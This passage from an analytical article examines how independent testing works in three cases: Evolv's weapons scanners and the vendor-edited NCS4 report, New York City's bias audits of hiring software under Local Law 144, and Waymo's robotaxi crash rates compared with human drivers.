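Evolv did agree to a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi. In October 2021, NCS4 tested Express at the entrances to a professional soccer match in Columbus, Ohio. Three security professionals scored it in 41 "functional areas", from 0 for failing the requirements to 3 for meeting them with no recommendations. The public report appeared in March 2022 with an overall score of 2.84. In a post about the results, Evolv called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party".

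IPVM later used public records requests to obtain more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts, including a longer, private version of the report that the university had released by mistake. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reconstructs the process from these documents.

A draft agreement named Evolv as the test's "sponsor" at a fixed price. Two people familiar with the costs estimated that price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The public report did not disclose the relationship.

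Evolv also shaped the criteria. NCS4 sent Evolv a template in July 2021, and Evolv returned the final version the day before the test. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to anything in Evolv's drafts. The NCS4 director in charge thought the list "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding features that Evolv often showed in sales demonstrations. For knives, the final criteria required that Express be "capable of detecting" steel blades longer than five inches, but set no minimum detection rate, which mattered most to a school.

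When the first draft of the report arrived in December, an Evolv executive replied that the results "appear lower than expected". At least 14 drafts followed. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes one from January 2022 in which an Evolv employee, using tracked changes, deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected" and the score for knives. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a score of 2.3 for audible alarms, but NCS4 kept that score in the report.

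| | Public report | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 pages | 52 pages |
| Large knives | Merged into a score of 2.7 for all steel and iron weapons | 1.3 out of 3; 42% missed in 24 walk-throughs |
| Micro-compact pistols | Merged into the same 2.7 | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' advice on knives | Omitted | Be fully transparent with potential customers |

The overall score could hardly have revealed the problem with knives. IPVM points out that knife detection had no more weight in the score than an icon that turns red when a tablet loses its connection. If all 41 areas had equal weight, a scanner that missed every knife and scored 0 for knife detection instead of 1.3 would still have received 2.81 overall.

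NCS4 denies that Evolv edited the report directly. It says the tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback, and that it kept control of the documents and changed no individual ratings. Evolv says it never requested changes to the scores, which is hard to reconcile with the marketing chief's email. NCS4 also says that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that its reports are observations, not "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised the report as one.

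The test lost its independence because Evolv helped decide beforehand what would count as success, and afterwards what the public would read. The fee alone need not have compromised the test, since companies pay their auditors in many fields. NCS4 chose the three evaluators without Evolv, and the evaluators found the weakness and recommended disclosing it.

Evolv says a public list of weaknesses would give attackers a "blueprint". This is a good reason to withhold the makes of knife that get through, but a weaker one for withholding the overall miss rate, which BBC News published without naming any type of knife. Customers could ask for the private report under a non-disclosure agreement, but only if they knew it existed. The school district in Columbus, where the test took place, did not receive a copy before buying its scanners, according to WCNC Charlotte.

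### What 24 walk-throughs can settle

A miss rate of 42% in 24 walk-throughs means 10 misses. That is enough to refute the claim that Express detects all weapons, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the scanner misses a knife. For a share p measured in n independent trials, a standard 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

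With p = 10/24 and n = 24, this gives (0.497 ± 0.213) / 1.160, or roughly 24% to 61%. The scanner might miss anywhere from one large knife in four to three in five. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take about 370 walk-throughs, which a few people could probably do in a day or two.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the trials were not independent. IPVM reports that Express never detected some of the knives, while it evidently detected others often. With a different selection of knives, the average could have been much higher or lower, so a school would learn more from a separate rate for each type of knife. IPVM gives an overall detection rate of 53%, but NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* gives 58%, which matches 10 misses in 24.

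The results for guns were better, but they too rest on few trials. Express detected many types of gun every time. It missed micro-compact pistols twice and detected them 92% of the time, which implies 24 or 25 attempts. The same formula gives a miss rate for these pistols between 2% and about 25%.

### Missed weapons against false alarms

All these results apply to one sensitivity setting, which IPVM describes as among the highest available. Operators can change it. Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, but it reacts only to metal, which laptops and ring binders also contain. If the operator raises the sensitivity, weaker or less typical signals will trigger an alarm, so the scanner will catch more knives but also stop more pupils with binders.

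Utica's scanners missed weapons and raised false alarms within weeks. In October 2022, a police officer walked through a scanner twice with a service revolver without setting off an alarm. The system also mistook a seven-year-old's lunch box for a bomb. On October 31, a student at Proctor High School carried a hunting-style knife past the scanners and stabbed another student several times. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to the FTC filing cited by Gizmodo. The Intercept reports that Evolv had already advised using the highest setting after the revolver incident, so the setting in use on the day of the stabbing is unclear.

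The 50% almost certainly refers to people scanned, not to alarms, because a scanner would be doing remarkably well if only half of its alarms were false. At that rate, a school of 1,000 pupils would carry out about 500 needless searches every morning, and the scanner would lose its advantage over a metal detector. Utica replaced the scanners at its high school with ten metal detectors. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that it kept Evolv's system in its other 12 schools because it could not afford to replace it. Staff there later found three more knives on pupils, each time because somebody had reported them.

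Even at a lower false alarm rate, most alarms can be wrong. New York City tried Express in the subway from July to October 2024. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms, and police found 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, 12 of 130 alarms were correct, a positive predictive value of 9%. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman report far worse figures from schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, which they obtained through a records request.

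| | New York subway | Dorchester County schools |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| Alarms | 130 | 33,515 |
| Weapons found | 12 | 123 |
| Scans with a false alarm | 4.3% | 23% |
| Alarms that were correct | 9% | 0.4% |

The difference probably arose because pupils carry more laptops and binders than subway passengers do and are less likely to carry weapons. The scanners found a weapon in about one in 230 scans in the subway and one in 1,180 in the schools. The sensitivity settings may also have differed.

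Neither column includes weapons the scanners missed, because nobody searched the people who set off no alarm. This also makes a fall in the number of weapons found hard to interpret. Charlotte-Mecklenburg recorded 31 guns on its campuses in the 2021–22 school year and only three in the part of the following year for which it had figures. The scanners may have deterred pupils from bringing guns, as the district believes, but the count would not include any guns that went undetected.

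Evolv's more recent answer to the trade-off is to screen bags separately. Evolv (2026) describes a customer whose older scanners raised alerts for about 5% of people at sensitivity level D. With newer scanners and a separate machine for bags, the customer could use the higher levels E and F while alerts stayed between 2% and 6%. This is an improvement for the people walking through, but the figures leave out alerts from the bag machine and don't show how many more knives the scanner catches at level F than at level D.

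### The FTC's complaint and order

On November 26, 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv in federal court, along with a settlement the company had already signed. The first count concerned false or unsupported claims about what Express could do, and the second concerned the NCS4 report. According to the complaint, Evolv presented the report as independent validation without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences.

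A judge approved the order on December 5. The text, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about matters such as weapons detection and false alarms if they are not misleading and Evolv already holds "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have produced this evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. EFF therefore overstated the order when it wrote that it blocks Evolv from making any representations about these matters. The order puts the burden of proof on the seller, but it does not set a minimum detection rate, require Evolv to publish its tests, or rule out tests that Evolv pays for.

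The order also let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. This option covered schools and districts that had signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023, but excluded those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Most of the excluded buyers had been able to see the scanners in use, though false alarms are much easier to notice in a pilot than missed knives.

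All five commissioners voted to file the case, but they disagreed over the right to cancel. The provision the FTC used permits injunctions, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it does not let the agency recover money for past deception. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the contracts contained no right to cancel. A school that left early could have owed fees for the entire term. In Holyoak's view, the order rewrote the contracts and gave schools, in effect, a refund, which only a different provision allows.

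*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) called the remedy "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but accepted it. Ferguson reasoned that a company that keeps enforcing a contract it won by deception is still breaking the law, and that a court can order it to stop. Undoing the contracts altogether would also have meant refunding what the schools had already paid, which the order did not require. If Holyoak is right, a school misled by a vendor may have to keep paying even after the regulator has acted.

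Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and disagreed with the allegations. It told NBC Chicago that the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products. But the complaint alleged that Express had failed to detect weapons in schools, so the distinction is less clear than Evolv suggests. Evolv also said it had always encouraged customers to test the technology themselves.

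### Schools that stayed, and later tests

Neither the FTC nor Evolv appears to have published the number of schools that cancelled. Evolv estimated that the eligible contracts brought in about 4% of its annual recurring revenue, so it would have lost little revenue even if every eligible school had cancelled. An article by Cera and Koppelman in December 2024, with the cancellation period still open, found little sign that schools were leaving. Districts in Columbus, Louisville, Mobile, Niagara Falls, Rio Rancho in New Mexico and Madera in California said they were satisfied or nothing had changed. An investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares, which gave the publisher an interest in good news about the company. Several of these districts are also large and may have bought too many scanners to qualify for cancellation.

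Their reasons were mostly practical. Security staff credited the scanners with finding guns and deterring pupils from bringing them, and liked being able to see where on the body an object was. Two districts had also run their own checks. Rio Rancho said its staff routinely tested the scanners' accuracy. Madera's safety director had police officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and noted that some small knives could pass at lower settings. Most schools could run this kind of test. As with the X-ray software, 59 reasonably independent trials without a miss would support a miss rate below 5% for the weapons and setting tested.

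Evolv's shareholders sued the company over its statements about the product, its testing and its accounts. In April 2026 they asked a court for preliminary approval of a $15 million settlement, which would cover about 9% of their estimated maximum losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The company has continued to grow, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, some of them in education, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

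Evolv now lists tests by the Transportation Security Administration, by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025 and by the National Safe Skies Alliance in 2024, plus one it commissioned from a firm called Metrix NDT. These may well be better tests than the one in Columbus, but the Homeland Security and Safe Skies reports are open only to authorised organisations, and Evolv shares the Metrix report with customers under a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026, Evolv's product page, *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide*, still cited NCS4 as a third-party tester, alongside Metrix and another firm. Evolv also notes that there is no universal standard for weapons detection, so a school that obtained two of these reports might still be unable to compare their results.

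## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

Unlike weapons scanners, hiring software in New York City has a common measure that auditors must calculate and buyers must publish. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain software to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has measured, within the past year, how its results differ by sex and race. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The law, Local Law 144, therefore provides early evidence of what happens when a government requires an independent, numerical check.

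### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules cover software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the rules define narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight is exempt. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law, attributes the narrow definition to industry lobbying and reports that most companies considered their tools exempt.

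The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

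The law prescribes a metric but sets no pass mark. If an audit finds a large disparity, the employer may keep using the software unchanged as long as it publishes the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's drafters expected job seekers, concern for reputation and the risk of lawsuits to push employers towards fairer software.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

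If the software sorts candidates into those who advance and those who don't, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the city's rules, 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) advance. White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84.

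Many readers of these audits compare the ratio with 0.8, a figure from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines. Under that rule, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination, so an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one does not guarantee that its hiring is lawful. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule, but most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed felt obliged to address it for their clients.

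The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. The ratio of 0.84 in the city's example passes, yet if the software really selected Black and white applicants at the same rate, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Only the ratio for Native American women, 0.79, is below 0.8. Seven of 17 advanced, and an eighth would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

An auditor could also leave that ratio out, because the rules allow this for any group under 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish this exemption because it removes groups that are often the most exposed to bias. They are right that the gap matters, but a ratio based on 17 people is hardly informative, so combining several years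 of data would help more than publishing the ratio.

Even a reliable ratio is little evidence of whether the software judges people well, since software that chose candidates at random would score close to 1. A low ratio may also reflect differences in the qualifications of the people who applied. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing firm Eticas.ai, still find the city's choice of measure understandable. An auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing which applicants would have done the job well, and employers never find that out about the people they reject.

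### Scores above the median

Some software gives each candidate a score and leaves the employer to decide how high a score is enough. For this software, the auditor calculates a scoring rate for each group, which is the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The result is the impact ratio the employer would have if it advanced the top half of its applicants. An employer that interviews ten people out of 500 needs the ratio for the top 2%, which this calculation doesn't provide.

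Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show how the median can hide a disparity. In one of their examples, two groups both average 50 points, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviations are 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the official ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only people scoring above 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second get an interview, and the ratio of interview rates is 0.2.

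They also examined ten scoring models from a recruitment company, with data on 77,460 candidates. The company's real cut-off was 50 points out of 100, which was not always close to the median. In three of 20 comparisons, covering sex and ethnicity for each model, the ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In a fourth comparison, the ratio for Asian candidates was just below 0.8 at the median but 0.91 at the cut-off. The other 16 comparisons had the same result under the official measure, which uses the median, as at the real cut-off. The official measure is therefore a rough guide, and an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off can get a more accurate result.

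### Missing demographic data

Employers often do not know every applicant's race or sex. The rules forbid auditors to fill the gap with estimates, as Cen and Alur point out, so these applicants drop out of the calculation and the summary only states how many there were. The city's example has 250 of them. The ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants could change considerably depending on who they were, even if the selection rate for white applicants stays the same:

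| Assumption about the 250 applicants | Selection rate for Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published figure | 170/390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
| 38 are Black (the same share as among the others), all rejected | 170/428 = 39.7% | 0.77 |
| All are Black, all rejected | 170/640 = 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All are Black, all selected | 420/640 = 65.6% | 1.27 |

It would take only 22 rejected Black applicants among the 250 to bring the ratio below 0.8.

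In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated such bounds for audits published by employers and vendors. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Where an audit disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which all those applicants belong to whichever group is being examined. The researchers consider this unlikely. If the applicants with missing data have the same demographic mix as the others, the share falls to 28%.

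These bounds show that a reported pass may prove little, but they are not evidence that the software discriminates. Auditors could easily narrow the bounds, because the employer knows which of the unidentified applicants advanced. If most of the 250 had advanced, for instance, the worst case in the table would be impossible. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for these applicants too.

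### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

An employer for which no audit was found may not be breaking the law, so we can't conclude that about 95% of employers were. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software is exempt. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has withheld or posted somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and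 23 of these said the law did not apply to them, which outsiders could not check.

The published audits may be the more favorable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining may be rational, because a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines.

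Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios (for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and 14 combinations), so most audits can include a low ratio even if low ratios are rare.

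The quality of the audits varied widely. Employers without enough real data are allowed to use test data, and 16% of the reports did. Some of these audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, so their results had nothing to do with the software. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the highest selection rate is the denominator. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

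### How the employer depends on the vendor

The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, although a vendor usually builds and maintains the software. It does so mainly because the city can regulate employers within its limits but few of the vendors, most of which are based elsewhere. An employer may therefore be responsible for a product that it cannot inspect.

In the city's own example, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data on applicants to several employers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the software before. Pooling produces larger samples, but it can hide what happens at any one company. If one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, its ratio is 0.6. If a larger employer advances 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women, the pooled rates are 50% for men and 46% for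 women, and both employers can publish a ratio of 0.92.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. They found matching results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all apparently about tools from the vendor HireVue. One plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers. That would be legal, but a JetBlue applicant learns little about JetBlue from such figures.

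Auditors also depend on employers and vendors for data. Groves and colleagues report that auditors struggle to get it, and the law does not specify what access they should have. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say auditors have to trust the data they do receive. They suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and run them in full, together with the developers and auditors, to check that the data match the real product. Without such checks, the vendor still decides what data goes into an audit, even if the auditor does the calculations independently.

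The law firm DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law (*Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). An employer can at least check the audit's central figure, the impact ratio, which requires only a list of who applied, who advanced, and their race and sex where known. It can also calculate the ratio using its real cut-off score instead of the median.

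### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

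According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The comparison therefore shows how badly the city checked companies that had published something, but it doesn't cover any others.

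The city relied on complaints for those, but they seldom reached it. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and only three got through to the right department, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. With so few calls, the true success rate was probably between 9% and 53%, using the same interval method as for the weapons scanner earlier. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received two complaints about hiring software in two years.

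The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the software. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to pursue all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The department's lack of evidence is a weak sign of compliance, because an agency that relies on complaints and rarely receives them would see little evidence however many employers broke the law.

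### The case for the law, and developments in 2026

Wright and colleagues criticise the law but credit it with making employers measure outcomes, discuss what their software does and consider whether they need it. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino welcome the law as a step towards standard independent audits and a precedent for other places. The law's critics could collect and compare 116 audits only because it required employers to publish figures based on a common formula. Still, nobody can tell from these figures whether discrimination in hiring has fallen.

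WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will enforce the law more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the FTC and now has more money and staff. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*. The city's audit law only requires employers to measure and disclose discrimination, but Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026. The Illinois law also requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

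Researchers have proposed two changes that would make violations of Local Law 144 easier to detect. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the results. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using the software, and would have the city publish all audits in one place. An inspector who found an employer using software without a registered audit would then know that the employer had broken the law.

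## Robotaxi crash rates measured on public roads

Outsiders can count the harm from robotaxis directly, whereas New York City's audits produce a ratio that may or may not reflect discrimination. American companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes to a federal regulator, and Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, also publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Anyone can divide the crashes by the miles and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo says its cars drove 271.3 million such miles up to the end of June 2026 and had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) dates these latest figures to late September.

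### From crash reports to a crash rate

A 2021 order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact, however slight. Waymo counts its crashes from these public reports, regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which its car was untouched or legally parked, because police records of human drivers' crashes also omit such vehicles.

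Waymo then sorts the crashes by severity. One class covers crashes in which any road user reported an injury, and another covers those in which any vehicle's airbag went off. For the most serious class, Waymo requests the police report and includes the crash if the police recorded that anyone suffered an incapacitating injury or died. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown".

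The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. It covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and excludes freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because Waymo's rate is per vehicle. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

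Waymo makes two adjustments to this benchmark. The first, introduced in March 2025 (Waymo, 2025), accounts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three crashes per million miles, but if Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five. The second adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half. It doesn't adjust the other two classes for underreporting, which if anything favours the human drivers.

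| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes against expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 against 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 against 1,024 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages and differences. The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Under this model, three observed crashes are compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. The expected count at the human rate is 58, so Waymo's true rate is probably 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Some police reports are also missing, and if five "unknown" crashes turned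 out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 86%.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These 88 rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

### The insurance institute's recount

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) used the same federal reports but made them comparable with human crash data in a different way. The three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, while the IIHS researchers kept only the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

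The researchers began with 1,692 records from all companies, dated July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, so the records covered 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, such as running over small debris. That left 736 with a usable description. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, counting "maybe" as yes. Of the 736, 159 crashes (22%) qualified, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

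The result depends heavily on this judgement. Before any crashes were rejected, the sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes. Rejecting 308 of them lowered Waymo's rate to 1.28, which is 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%). The researchers acknowledge that the judgement is subjective, but they would have to have wrongly rejected about 140 crashes for Waymo to be no better than human drivers. They also found that the reports mentioned police involvement for 68% of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they had rejected.

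| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The higher rate in Austin is very uncertain because it comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

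A Waymo spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study "confirms" the company's earlier analyses. The study's results point in the same direction, using a method that avoids Waymo's adjustments. But its 50 million miles are part of Waymo's 271 million, so it isn't a separate body of evidence. It also ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the most recent four fifths of Waymo's miles.

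The institute has some connection to Waymo, because researchers from both helped write a checklist for studies of this kind. But it paid for the study itself and published the unfavourable figure for Austin, whereas Evolv helped edit the report on its scanner. The institute still had to take the mileage from Waymo. Waymo would have had to overstate its miles threefold to produce a false 68% reduction. That seems unlikely for a fleet that operates in public view, but no regulator requires the mileage figure.

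The researchers counted 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, but could not calculate a rate because other companies don't publish mileage comparable to Waymo's. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the present data system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, publish one complete record per crash and stop companies from redacting whole descriptions. Without these changes, somebody has to read every report, which becomes impractical as fleets grow.

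### Objections to the human benchmark

The choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage. The table below compares the institute's data on human drivers' injury crashes in four of Waymo's cities with Waymo's own benchmark. The third column corrects the institute's figures for unreported crashes using Waymo's method. All rates are per million miles.

| | Human drivers, IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars |
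|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the institute's, probably because the institute's area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, and because Waymo's location adjustment gives more weight to the busiest streets. Waymo's choice is reasonable, since dense areas have more crashes per mile, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends on it. Against the institute's uncorrected figures, Waymo's rate would be 47% lower in San Francisco and 50% to 63% lower in the other three cities. This comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because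 Waymo reports injuries that the police never hear about. Waymo's rate is therefore lower even against an unfavourable benchmark, but the narrow confidence intervals understate the uncertainty about how much lower.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare with either average drivers or sober and attentive ones, but add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". Waymo's cars are also newer than most. To account for this, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25 million Waymo miles with claims from human drivers in recent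 models. Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than these drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

Robotaxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, the car was empty. Waymo points out that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags go off even when nobody is sitting behind them. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the effect.

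The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average. This may make Waymo look worse in the comparison, because crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The cities covered also have little snow, so the results don't measure how safely Waymo would drive in a Boston or Chicago winter.

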